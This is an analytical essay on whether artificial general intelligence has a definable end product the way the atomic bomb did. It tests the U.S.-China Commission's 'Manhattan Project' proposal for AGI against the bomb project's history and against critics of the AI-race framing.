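# Does artificial general intelligence have a definable end product, as the atomic bomb project did?

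## What would it mean for AGI to have a deliverable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. Definitions differ on how much of that work the AI must do and how well. Since 2024, some US advisers and writers have proposed or predicted a federal crash program for AGI, meaning one that spends heavily and pursues several approaches at once to reach a single goal quickly. Their model is the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs in 1945. Critics reply that the Manhattan Project had a definite thing to build and that AGI is not such a thing. Much of the dispute is over whether AGI has a deliverable, an end product that a program could exist to produce.

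### The proposal

The best-known call for such a program came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in October 2000 to report each year on how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security. The commission can recommend laws but cannot pass or fund them. All twelve members voted to approve USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which went to the leaders of both chambers on November 19, 2024, with 32 recommendations. The commissioners chose ten of these as the most important and listed the one on AGI first.

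The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

The Commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the funding for them. It also recommended that the secretary of defense assign a "DX rating" to items in the AI ecosystem. DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which requires suppliers to fill rated orders before their other business. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment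 to counter China* pointed out that the Commission gave no dollar figure for any of this.

One word of the definition varies between published copies. The printed report says AGI would "surpass" the sharpest human minds, while the Commission's own web page, USCC's *Recommendations*, has "usurp". Fox News quoted the first version, and Burgan, a reporter at the trade outlet MeriTalk, quoted the second. "Surpass" is the better guide. It appears in the report's executive summary, technology chapter and full list of recommendations, and Luong (2026), a member of the Commission's staff, used it again when restating the definition in *Two Loops*. It also makes more sense, because to usurp is to take somebody's place, and whether AI does that depends on what people allow as well as on what the AI can do.

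In February 2025 Axios asked two of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, what the project would entail. Kuiken, who said he had proposed the idea to his colleagues, first explained why the United States should be the first mover, then said, "It has to be contract vehicles with AI companies." He did not describe what the contracts would buy, and said of the details, "We sort of left that to the executive branch." He compared the plan to the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project, which he described as contracts with industry to put a man on the moon or develop the atomic bomb. Later he called it a "strategic North Star project". That phrase may imply a direction rather than a destination like Apollo's, since navigators use the North Star to hold a course and never reach it, but this may read too much into a figure of speech in an edited interview.

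Five months before the Commission reported, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a forecast along similar lines in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers in a secure location and a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He expected an arrangement more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than outright nationalization. He presented the main claim as a prediction, though he also argued that government control was the only sane option.

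The goal of Aschenbrenner's project, however, is superintelligence, which he defines as "AI systems much smarter than humans". He sees AGI as a step on the way, and expects superintelligence to follow "shortly thereafter". The two best-known versions of the Manhattan Project idea therefore have different goals, though it is hard to say how different. The second half of the Commission's definition describes AI that beats the sharpest human minds at every task, which is already much of what people mean by superintelligence.

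Another term that recurs in the dispute is "general-purpose technology", which means a technology, such as electricity, whose value comes from many uses that spread through an economy over time. Engineers finished particular power stations, but electricity as a whole had no completion date, and factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors. In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the USCC itself urged Congress to "unlock biology as a general-purpose technology" before the end of the decade, and expected the largest returns by mid-century. A crash program might suit AGI if it is like the bomb, but if it is more like electricity, the program's goal is much less clear.

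### Four tests

"Does AGI have a deliverable?" combines several questions, so two people can disagree about it while answering different ones. It can be split into four tests, which are whether a project has a specification, an acceptance test, a stopping point and a payoff on completion. This set doesn't come from any statute or engineering code, but it is useful because a project can fail any one test and pass the rest. A road bridge, for example, passes all four reasonably well.

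A specification describes in advance what must be built. For a bridge, it gives the span, the number of lanes, the heaviest truck it must carry and the clearance for ships underneath. A performance specification leaves the design open. For example, a county can ask for any bridge that carries forty-ton trucks across the river and let the bidders choose between steel and concrete. But if the county asks only for "a much better crossing", the bidders will price different jobs.

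An acceptance test is an agreed check of whether the specified thing has been built. Before the bridge opens, inspectors who do not work for the builder can park loaded trucks on the deck, measure how far it sags and compare the result with the engineers' calculations. The county and the builder agreed on this check before work began. A project can have an exact specification but no acceptance test. For example, a promise that a bridge will stand for three hundred years is clear, but nobody can check it on opening day.

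A stopping point is a state after which the program's main work is finished. When a bridge is complete, the construction budget closes and the crews leave for another job, although painters will come back for as long as it stands. A hospital's goal of seeing every emergency patient within an hour has no stopping point, even though managers can define it precisely and measure it every week, because the hospital has to keep meeting it.

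Payoff on completion is the benefit of having the finished product, without years of further adoption. A new bridge provides it when drivers can skip the detour on the first morning. But if the county has not built the approach roads, the bridge can match its drawings and pass inspection, and the project can close its budget, without any benefit to drivers, because they cannot reach the bridge.

Projects can meet these tests to different degrees. Engineers redesign bridges, and owners and builders argue over defects for years. We should therefore ask how far AGI falls short of an ordinary engineering project on each test, and whether a better-written specification could make up the difference.

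### Applying them to the Commission's definition

The Commission wrote a performance specification, which reasonably described what the system must be able to do and not how to build it. But the two halves of its definition set different standards. A system that equals a competent accountant at accounting, a competent chemist at chemistry, and so on through every field would, on a natural reading, satisfy the first half, since it is as good as human capabilities across all domains. It would fail the second half, which requires it to beat the best person alive at every task. Nobody knows how much work it would take to get from the first standard to the second, so a program manager would want to know which one Congress was funding.

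Other terms also need to be specified. The Commission did not list the cognitive domains, so it is unclear whether they include guiding a surgical robot or calming a frightened child. It also did not say how reliable or fast the system must be, or how much it may cost to run. A system that matches a top lawyer at a thousand times the lawyer's fee arguably meets the definition but would be of little use. Many of these points could be settled quickly by picking numbers, but different choices produce different projects, and nothing in the definition favors one over another.

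The Commission's recommendation sets no acceptance test and names no examiner. The phrase "every task" makes such a test hard to design, because one failure is enough to refute the claim and no number of successes can prove it. Suppose an examiner draws 1,000 tasks at random and the system beats the best human on all of them. By a standard statistical rule, the examiner can then be 95 percent confident that the system falls short on fewer than about 3 tasks in 1,000. That would be extraordinary, but it would not rule out failures on other tasks. The examiner would also need a list of all cognitive tasks to draw from, and no such list exists.

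Two years later, the Commission's reference material still had this gap. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for Congress and the public updated in October 2026, has no entry for AGI and mentions it only in passing, under robots and other "embodied AI". Under "Benchmarks", the standardized tests developers use to compare models, the Commission cautions that a high score does not always carry over to real-world use and that no single global standard exists.

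Governments can write checkable technology goals. In its 2025 list, USCC proposed a "Quantum First" goal that quantum computers should outperform ordinary ones in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science by 2030. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as an advantage in drug discovery, but the goal is much narrower than every task in every domain. China's 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for Chinese products' share of the home market, including 80 percent for electric vehicles and batteries and 70 percent for industrial robots, according to USCC's 2024 technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. Because the targets were numbers, the South China Morning Post could claim in April 2024 that China had met or exceeded 86 percent of them. Market shares are not a finished product, and they can fall again, but anyone with the sales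 figures can check them.

The recommendation suggests two different stopping points. "Acquiring" a capability sounds like an event, after which the program can wind down. But the clause on contracts refers to "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", and leadership is a position relative to a rival. A country can lead without having AGI if its rival is further behind, and it can lose the lead after getting AGI if the rival builds something better, so a program with that goal continues until the competition ends.

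The word "racing" also implies that the United States and China share a goal, which they may not. Luong notes that the Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers, in Chinese documents, to broadly capable AI and does not equate it with human intelligence. China's policy under that heading stresses goals such as manufacturing productivity, with models tailored to particular industries. If that is right, the United States could acquire what the Commission defined and find that China had been competing for factory output and worldwide use of its models. This is one analyst's reading, and several Chinese companies build models near the frontier, so the two countries' aims may overlap more than the documents suggest.

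The Commission had the most to say about the test of payoff on completion, though it was discussing a group of technologies and not AGI alone. Its technology chapter held that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power and gain economically far into the century. That is a large payoff, but it comes from staying ahead over a long period. The chapter also described AI, along with quantum technology, biotechnology and others, as a potential "force multiplier" that speeds up innovation and adoption and supports future industries. People usually describe general-purpose technologies this way, and the benefits of those technologies arrive only once the things needed to use them are in place.

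A defender of the Commission could reasonably reply that a system that surpassed everyone at every task could do much of the adopting itself, such as rewriting a company's software, retraining its staff and planning the new factory. Electricity took decades to adopt partly because people had to work out what to do with it. This reply is weaker for steps that need physical construction, legal permission or the consent of the people affected, and it applies only to a system that fully meets the definition. If a program settles for a less demanding version of AGI, more of the payoff depends on people outside the program.

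Aschenbrenner's proposal defines its goal even more loosely than the Commission's, but it is far more definite about the payoff. "Much smarter than humans" specifies no domains and no margin. In *The Project*, however, Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of months could prove decisive in a military conflict, which would make possession valuable almost at once. He also sketches a rough stopping point, when "the initial peril has passed" and companies can turn to civilian uses. But that is a condition of world politics, which engineers could not certify.

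All of this counts against the recommendation as written, but less against the idea of an AGI program, because a recommendation to Congress is a few paragraphs long and the detail normally comes later, in statutes and contracts. Kuiken said as much when he left the detail to the executive branch. The critics make the stronger objection that officials trying to write the missing specification would find nothing in the technology to base it on. Kuiken's comparison assumes that the builders of the atomic bomb knew from the start what they had to deliver.

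## How fixed a target was the atomic bomb?

The goal of the atomic bomb project became definite over about four years, between the discovery of fission at the end of 1938 and the opening of the Los Alamos laboratory in 1943. It then stayed the same until the end of the war, while the methods for reaching it changed several times. This history still matters to policy. As Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, nuclear weapons have become the leading analogy for AI, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

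### From fission to a one-sentence goal

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that it seemed to turn into much lighter elements, according to the American Institute of Physics' timeline of fission research. Over the Christmas holidays, the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the neutrons were splitting uranium nuclei. Each split releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the chain reaction sustains itself.

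Experiments in the spring of 1940 neither definitely proved nor definitely disproved that a chain reaction would happen in practice, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the project. A year later, the American effort still had no defined end product. The physicist Arthur Compton reviewed the work for the government that spring, and his *Report of the Uranium Committee* described its subject as the "possible military aspects" of fission. He recommended six months of more intense research.

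Frisch, by then a refugee in Birmingham, had already asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls the narrower question of what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235, the lighter form of uranium that makes up about 0.7 percent of the natural metal. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, told the British government that any amount above a critical size would explode with roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of dynamite, while a smaller amount was safe. They put the critical size at about a pound. They called this figure the only uncertainty in their conclusions and said scientists could settle it as soon as somebody had separated a small amount of uranium-235.

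Frisch and Peierls calculated that the critical mass of uranium-235 was about 600 grams, but the modern figure is about 46 kilograms, according to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. They were off by a factor of more than seventy because they overestimated how readily neutrons split uranium-235. Yet Reed had concluded in an earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), that their analysis was "fundamentally sound". Both judgments can be right, because Frisch and Peierls had identified the correct quantity to measure, and later scientists could correct its value.

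The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to look into the idea. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" and now thought a uranium bomb practicable. It predicted that a bomb with 25 pounds of active material would have the destructive effect of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could make enough material for three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943.

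These predictions changed minds in Washington. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history of the program, credits the report with helping to bring about a turning point in the American effort, because it offered specific plans from scientists whom the president's advisers trusted. One of those advisers, James Conant, had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he told colleagues in September 1941 that they had now shown him plans for "a definite, highly effective weapon", and that the country had to build it first and put everything it had into the job. For Conant, at least, a definite goal was a large part of the case for funding the work.

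The committee was much less reliable on cost, timing and methods. Its estimate of £5 million for one plant was roughly $20 million at the time. The United States eventually spent about $1.6 billion on the sites that made the bomb materials, although it built several plants. The first bomb was ready about a year and a half after the date the committee had given for its material. The committee also dismissed plutonium, thermal diffusion and the electromagnetic method of separating uranium, all of which the Americans later used.

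By 1943 the goal could be stated in one sentence. Early in his introductory lectures at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, the physicist Robert Serber said the laboratory's purpose was "to produce a practical military weapon in the form of a bomb", with the energy coming from a fast chain reaction in one or more materials known to undergo fission. This specified the physical process and the use but left the choice of material open.

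### Why physics supplied a threshold

Physicists could be this definite about an unbuilt device because a chain reaction has a threshold. If each fission causes an average of *k* new fissions, each generation is *k* times as large as the one before, and after *n* generations the number of fissions per generation has been multiplied by *kⁿ*. The reaction therefore dies out if *k* is even slightly below 1 and grows if *k* is even slightly above 1. If a reaction starts with a million fissions and *k* is 0.99, the thousandth generation after that has about 43. If *k* is 1.01, it has about 21 billion.

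The value of *k* depends partly on the size of the lump of material. Neutrons escape through the surface, and a larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so it loses a smaller share of them. This is why there is a critical size. Scientists could calculate that size from properties of the nucleus and improve the calculation as they measured those properties more accurately.

Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago crossed the threshold in a controlled experiment on December 2, 1942. The team had stacked uranium and graphite into a pile in a squash court, with cadmium rods inside to absorb neutrons. The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* describes how a colleague drew out the last rod in steps while Fermi checked the neutron counts on a slide rule. Before the final step, Fermi told Compton, "this is going to do it." At 3:25 p.m. he announced that the reaction was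 self-sustaining, and he let it run for 28 minutes. The pile reached a *k* of 1.0006 and produced only about half a watt. The team had predicted where the threshold lay, and their measurements confirmed it.

The pile was a slow reactor, however, and a bomb needed a much faster reaction. The MAUD Committee had warned that the bomb's main principle "cannot be tested on a small scale", since anything below the critical size would do nothing. Scientists therefore had to calculate that size, and their calculations were still very rough. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who had just taken charge of the project, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material each bomb would need. He expected an answer of 25 or 50 percent. They told him their estimate was correct within a factor of ten, so a figure of a hundred pounds could mean anything from ten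 to a thousand. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere from ten to a thousand guests.

So the kind of weapon was fixed well before anyone could put reliable numbers on it. Groves knew what he was supposed to build but could not tell how large a factory he needed.

### A fixed goal and an unknown route

Writers who reject the comparison with AI tend to stress how well defined the bomb problem was. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina argue that the project addressed "a highly constrained technical problem" and needed very little new nuclear physics. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar takes a similar view in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, dating the essentials of the theory to about the summer of 1942 and describing most of what followed as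 engineering. I think they are right that the goal was well defined, but they make the work sound more predictable than it was.

The management scholar Sylvain Lenfle gives the better account of the work itself in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011), which draws on the project's official histories and on memoirs, including Groves's story of the caterer and Serber's statement of purpose. By unforeseeable uncertainty, Lenfle means that managers cannot list in advance what might go wrong, so they cannot plan for it. One response is to pursue several approaches at once. Groves's rule was that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money.

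The rule shaped the production of bomb material from the beginning. By 1941 scientists had identified seven ways of separating uranium-235, and plutonium, an artificial element, offered an alternative. In December 1942 the project's leaders decided to build three major plants, two for uranium and one for plutonium. They expected at least one method to fail, as Groves told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, in April 1945. None did, but none proved good enough for the project to abandon the others safely (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*).

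Bomb design went less smoothly. Los Alamos gave priority to a relatively simple design, the gun, which its scientists hoped to use with either uranium or plutonium. A small group worked on a harder design, implosion, as a backup. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor and found that its nuclei split spontaneously five times as often as those in an earlier sample from a cyclotron. By July the scientists had concluded that a plutonium gun would never work. The uranium plants were also behind schedule, so, as Lenfle points out, the project had no working design for plutonium and lacked the uranium for the gun.

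Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, reorganized the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. But he wrote to Groves on July 18 that the laboratory should wind down the plutonium gun work in a way that would let it resume within a month, in case the new measurements were misleading. Some scientists doubted that implosion was possible, and the laboratory probably did not freeze the design until the end of February 1945. A newly measured property of plutonium had ruled out the laboratory's main plan, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the science was finished before the project began.

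The uranium side recovered differently. Until mid-1944, managers had treated the separation methods as competitors. Oppenheimer then suggested that thermal diffusion, which the project had earlier discarded, could slightly enrich uranium before it went to the other plants. By the spring of 1945, the project was running three methods in sequence. Lenfle's main finding is that managers of parallel approaches can combine, switch and add options, as well as select one.

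Lenfle also concludes more broadly that nobody can define the goal and the means of an exploratory project beforehand. The bomb project supports this conclusion much better on the means than on the goal. Serber's sentence from 1943 still described the weapons of August 1945. Lenfle himself explains that the uranium plants could feed one another because they all made the same product at different levels of enrichment. Managers could compare the methods for the same reason. The definition of a parallel strategy that he quotes from earlier research refers to "a single task", which any one successful approach would complete.

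Not knowing how to build AGI does not show that an AGI program lacks a target, since nobody knew how to build a plutonium bomb in the summer of 1944 either. An unknown method makes a crash program expensive and may be a reason to fund several approaches. To show that the target is missing, critics have to show that researchers using different methods could not agree on what they were trying to produce.

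### Trinity as an acceptance test

The project tested the implosion bomb, under the code name Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. Groves had resisted a test because of its cost but gave way because so much about the design was still uncertain.

Earlier estimates of the yield had been too low. Frisch and Peierls had expected a uranium bomb to match about 1,000 tons of high explosive, and the MAUD Committee had expected 1,800. In his April memorandum, Groves told Stimson to expect 4,000 to 6,000 tons from the implosion type. The Trinity explosion yielded about 20,000 tons, more than three times the top of that range.

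The Trinity explosion was stronger than predicted, but the discrepancy hardly mattered because the explosion was so far beyond that of any ordinary bomb of the same size. Martin and Halina observe that everyone on the project knew afterward that they had succeeded. Judging the test did not require a carefully chosen pass mark or an impartial examiner.

Trinity was a decisive acceptance test partly because the bomb worked so well. Project scientists had worried about a "fizzle", in which the reaction starts too early and releases only a fraction of the energy. A yield of 200 tons would still have been a nuclear explosion, and a larger blast than any single bomber could deliver with ordinary explosives, but officials might have disagreed about whether the device was the "practical military weapon" that Serber described. Groves had allowed for a poor result by planning a possible second test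 by August 1.

### What the comparison usually omits

In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) makes a different complaint, that people use the name to mean a large government investment in science and forget most of what made the original unusual. About 80 percent of the project's money went to the sites that produced the bomb materials, and only 4 percent to Los Alamos. The total was about $2 billion, five times the $400 million that the science administrator Vannevar Bush had estimated when he asked President Roosevelt to expand the work.

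Secrecy made this growth easier. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would ruin the secrecy, so the early money came from funds under the president's control. Officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions, and later told a small group of members enough to get further spending approved. A public recommendation to Congress, such as the U.S.-China Commission's, already departs from that secrecy. An AGI program that had to defend its budget every year would also need to explain its goal much more often than Groves did.

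Wellerstein also describes mission creep. The project began as a way to deter a German bomb, which turned out not to exist, and ended with attacks on Japanese cities. Groves, however, wrote to Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". That may describe military planning under Groves, but it does not fit the project's origins. Frisch and Peierls had proposed the bomb as a counter-threat to Germany and thought it might be unsuitable for British use because it would kill so many civilians. The scientists and officials pursued the same device throughout, but specifying it precisely did not keep its purpose from changing.

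The bomb project's economic setting also differed from AI's. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) emphasizes the private fortunes and borrowed money behind today's AI race, and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government could have closed the bomb program with little concern for investors, whether or not a halt to AI spending would cause a crash.

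### The finish line after 1945

By the time the Trinity test completed the first bomb, the project's leaders were already planning well beyond it. In April 1945, almost three months before the test, Groves expected to have an implosion bomb ready every ten days from late August and thought yields might eventually reach 100,000 tons. He also wrote to Stimson that the United States would be much safer if it "continues to lead" in atomic weapons, which is the same kind of open-ended goal as the Commission's "U.S. AGI leadership".

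The program slowed only temporarily after the war. Wellerstein says it languished until the late 1940s, as the expensive wartime plants declined and the government lacked a coherent atomic policy. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the United States built up a stockpile of many thousands of weapons. By the end of the 1950s both countries had also tested missiles that could carry warheads between continents, and each country's advances gave the other a reason to continue.

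The hydrogen bomb was part of the program from the start. Los Alamos kept a small group working throughout the war on the "Super", a weapon that would get most of its energy from fusing light nuclei. The laboratory's leaders knew the weapon would not be ready in time to be used in the war. The United States first tested such a device in 1952.

Aschenbrenner makes this history central to his argument about AI. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, opens with a section called "The Bomb and The Super". He writes that a single bomb did to Hiroshima roughly what hundreds of bombers had done to Tokyo, and that seven years later hydrogen bombs multiplied yields about a thousandfold. He regards the hydrogen bomb as arguably just as important a step as the atomic bomb, and expects the same pattern with AGI and superintelligence.

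This supports the critics on the question of stopping points. If the bomb was only a stage on the way to something much more powerful, then the atomic bomb project, the standard example of a finished project, was unfinished in the sense that mattered most to the Cold War. A government that funded AGI on Aschenbrenner's reasoning would have no reason to stop once it had built AGI, and he does not suggest that it should.

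The same history gives Aschenbrenner's side some support on specification, because it shows that a program can have two deliverables in succession. The hydrogen bomb was separate from the atomic bomb because it relied on fusion, a different physical process, and weapons scientists could say which kind of device they had tested. Aschenbrenner does not identify a comparable change between AGI and superintelligence. He writes that developers will "turn the crank one more time", or two or three more times, which suggests more of the same process. His analogy would be stronger if he could name something in AI that separates the two stages as clearly as fusion separated the two bombs.

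### Scoring the bomb

The bomb was a well-specified target, though less so than its reputation suggests. Serber's sentence stating the project's goal set no minimum yield, maximum weight or number of bombs. Engineers could use outside constraints to fill these gaps, since the available aircraft limited the weight and physics determined much of the rest.

The acceptance test was about as clear as such a test can be, but it covered only one of the two designs. The scientists understood the other, the uranium gun, well enough to trust their calculations, so Groves judged that it did not need a full-scale test, and its first nuclear explosion was over Hiroshima.

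The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki about three weeks after the Trinity test. It could use the bomb that soon only because the military had trained a special bomber group and built a base on the Pacific island of Tinian while the bomb was still being developed. Historians still dispute how much the bombings contributed to Japan's surrender.

The stopping point was the least fixed part of the bomb project's target. The first weapon had one, but the arms program did not. Because the bomb also led on to more powerful weapons, the objection that AGI would lead straight on to something more powerful does not distinguish the two. The contrast has to rest mainly on specification and the acceptance test, since the bomb's builders had a physical threshold to aim for and an explosion that showed they had succeeded.

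## Why do critics say AGI has no finish line?

In *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. They argue that the bomb made sense as a goal because an explosion left no doubt about success and the impact was immediate, helping to end the war and then reshaping world politics. By contrast, they think no level of AI ability has special significance, so nobody will be able to see AGI arrive, and its arrival will change little at first.

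In September 2025, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argued in a Foreign Affairs essay, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, that Washington should worry less about reaching AGI and more about using existing AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), adds that competition with China has no end state and that a leader's advances help its rivals catch up. These critics all object to the way officials talk about AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likened the contest to the space race, and *The Myth of the AI Race*, also in Foreign Affairs, describes a government that treats AI as having "a single finish line and a single victor".

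Put together, the objection runs roughly like this:

1. A crash program needs a finish line, meaning a point that people can recognize when they reach it and that is worth reaching first.
2. Nobody agrees on what counts as AGI.
3. No particular level of AI ability brings a jump in AI's effects on the world.
4. A country that reaches a given level first will not stay ahead for long.
5. AGI is therefore the wrong kind of goal for a crash program.

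The opening premise may be too strong, since governments have run large programs without a fixed end product. The argument depends mostly on the three premises about AI itself. Writers often treat these as a single claim, although each could be true while the other two were false.

Only the claim about short leads holds for the atomic bomb. Everyone knew what counted as an atomic bomb, and it brought a jump in destructive power, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years after the United States did. A short lead therefore doesn't prove that a project lacked a definable end product.

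In chipmaking, a clearly defined technology has given one company a lasting lead without a jump in performance. Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints very fine circuits using light with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometers, so nobody disputes which machines count. The Dutch company ASML is still the only one that makes them. Yet the first chips made this way were only modestly better than the ones before.

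If one laboratory's AI began improving itself much faster than rivals could follow, its effects might grow suddenly and the laboratory's lead might last, even while people still argued over whether to call the system AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this when they say that AI could reach recursive self-improvement without being AGI, or become AGI without it.

### Vague words and clear cases

Horowitz and Kahn's main argument is that AGI has no agreed definition. If "no one agrees on where the finish line is", they write, any policy of reaching it is "inherently dubious". Proposed definitions vary widely. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million, according to Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*.

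But a vague word can still have clear cases. Tokyo is plainly a city, even though no exact population turns a town into one. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, makes a similar point about the smartphone era, which began with phones that lacked many of today's features. A system that could do the work of everybody who works at a computer would be AGI on most definitions, even if people disagreed about borderline cases.

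A government could aim for a clear case of AGI and ignore the borderline ones. That would be expensive, because the clearest cases are also the hardest to achieve. Alternatively, Congress could choose a cutoff, as it does when it decides which companies count as small businesses. That would give the program a definition, although lawyers would argue about the wording.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer an answer to this that Horowitz and Kahn do not. They call the many definitions "a symptom, not the disease". People care about AGI because of the effects they expect from it, but a definition that anyone can apply when a model comes out has to describe the model itself. If a model's properties are only loosely linked to its effects, Congress could settle on a definition and still not know what effects to expect from a model that met it. On this view, the disagreement over definitions matters mainly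 because of the claim that no threshold brings a sudden jump in effects.

OpenAI's launch of its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, was a partial test of the observability argument. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Observers at the Trinity test, by contrast, could see for themselves that the bomb had worked.

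Brockman also suggested that future observers might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. This is close to the view of the critics Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that people can identify AGI only in retrospect.

They had also predicted that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. The launch is a weak test of this because OpenAI made no formal declaration. But Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. This is telling because AGI had a legal consequence only while the two companies kept one in their contract, and they could remove it.

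### Does any level of ability bring a jump?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against a jump mainly by separating capability from power. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, which is a property of the AI system. Power is the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people let the system do. They find both in Amodei's description of powerful AI. Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments involve power because they also require somebody to give the system an account, a budget and permission.

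The critics' clearest example is the medical researcher. However capable an AI system becomes, it cannot do all of a medical researcher's job unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which the critics think society should refuse to do. Two copies of the same model could therefore have very different effects in different places. Nobody could tell from the model alone when its effects would jump, because that would depend partly on laws and company rules.

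The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle how quickly people will hand over power to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under supervision because unsupervised failures are bad for business, and they want regulators to reinforce this. Arbel and Tokson agree that AGI has no finish line, but they are less confident about supervision. They warn that officials who believe they are in a race will delegate too much to AI agents to move faster. They see an early sign of this in Ukraine, where both sides use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

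If Arbel and Tokson are right, a crash program would shorten the delay between an AI system becoming capable and becoming powerful. A single order from a defense ministry could give the system control of many weapons. The system's power would then jump, even if its capability had risen smoothly for years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a technology affects the economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to develop useful products, train their workers and reorganize, and governments have to settle laws and norms. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread this way. Horowitz and Kahn add the example of the combustion engine, where the inventing country did not get most of the benefit. Nicolaus Otto invented the modern version in Germany in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company whose advantage lay in how it built them.

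Horowitz and Kahn also describe AI as a broad category of technologies rather than one object, with many inventors contributing and none capturing the whole market. Electricity works the same way, as an input to thousands of products. A navy needs electricity to build a submarine, but it buys power from the same grid as everyone else and keeps only the submarine's design secret. Governments that ran large electricity programs chose narrower goals, such as building dams or connecting farms. If AI is this kind of input, a state could buy it from companies and concentrate its own effort on the last few steps of turning it into a specific product.

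The comparison fits less well as AI becomes more capable, since a good enough system could do some of the work needed to adopt it. The amount of work left after the model is finished will vary by use, and is probably small for checking a proof and large for running a hospital.

Horowitz and Kahn draw a sharper contrast with the bomb in an earlier article, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that a nuclear weapon has binary value, since a country either has one or does not, and even the oldest and crudest model changes how other countries treat it. An old machine gun does not deter anyone in the same way. They group AI with machine guns, aircraft carriers and engines, whose value depends on how well they perform.

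They make an exception for superintelligence. A breakthrough there, they write, might have a binary effect by giving its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, although they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. The exception is large because Aschenbrenner wants his project to build superintelligence, and the second half of the U.S.-China Commission's definition comes close to it. The critics' argument therefore counts mainly against a program to build AI roughly as capable as people.

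Defenders of a program can also say that AI will spread faster than electricity did, because it reaches people through phones and networks they already have, while electric companies had to string wires to every building. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has passed 100 million daily users, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, according to Jon Rosenwasser, a former chief financial officer of the US intelligence community, in his 2026 Cipher Brief opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*.

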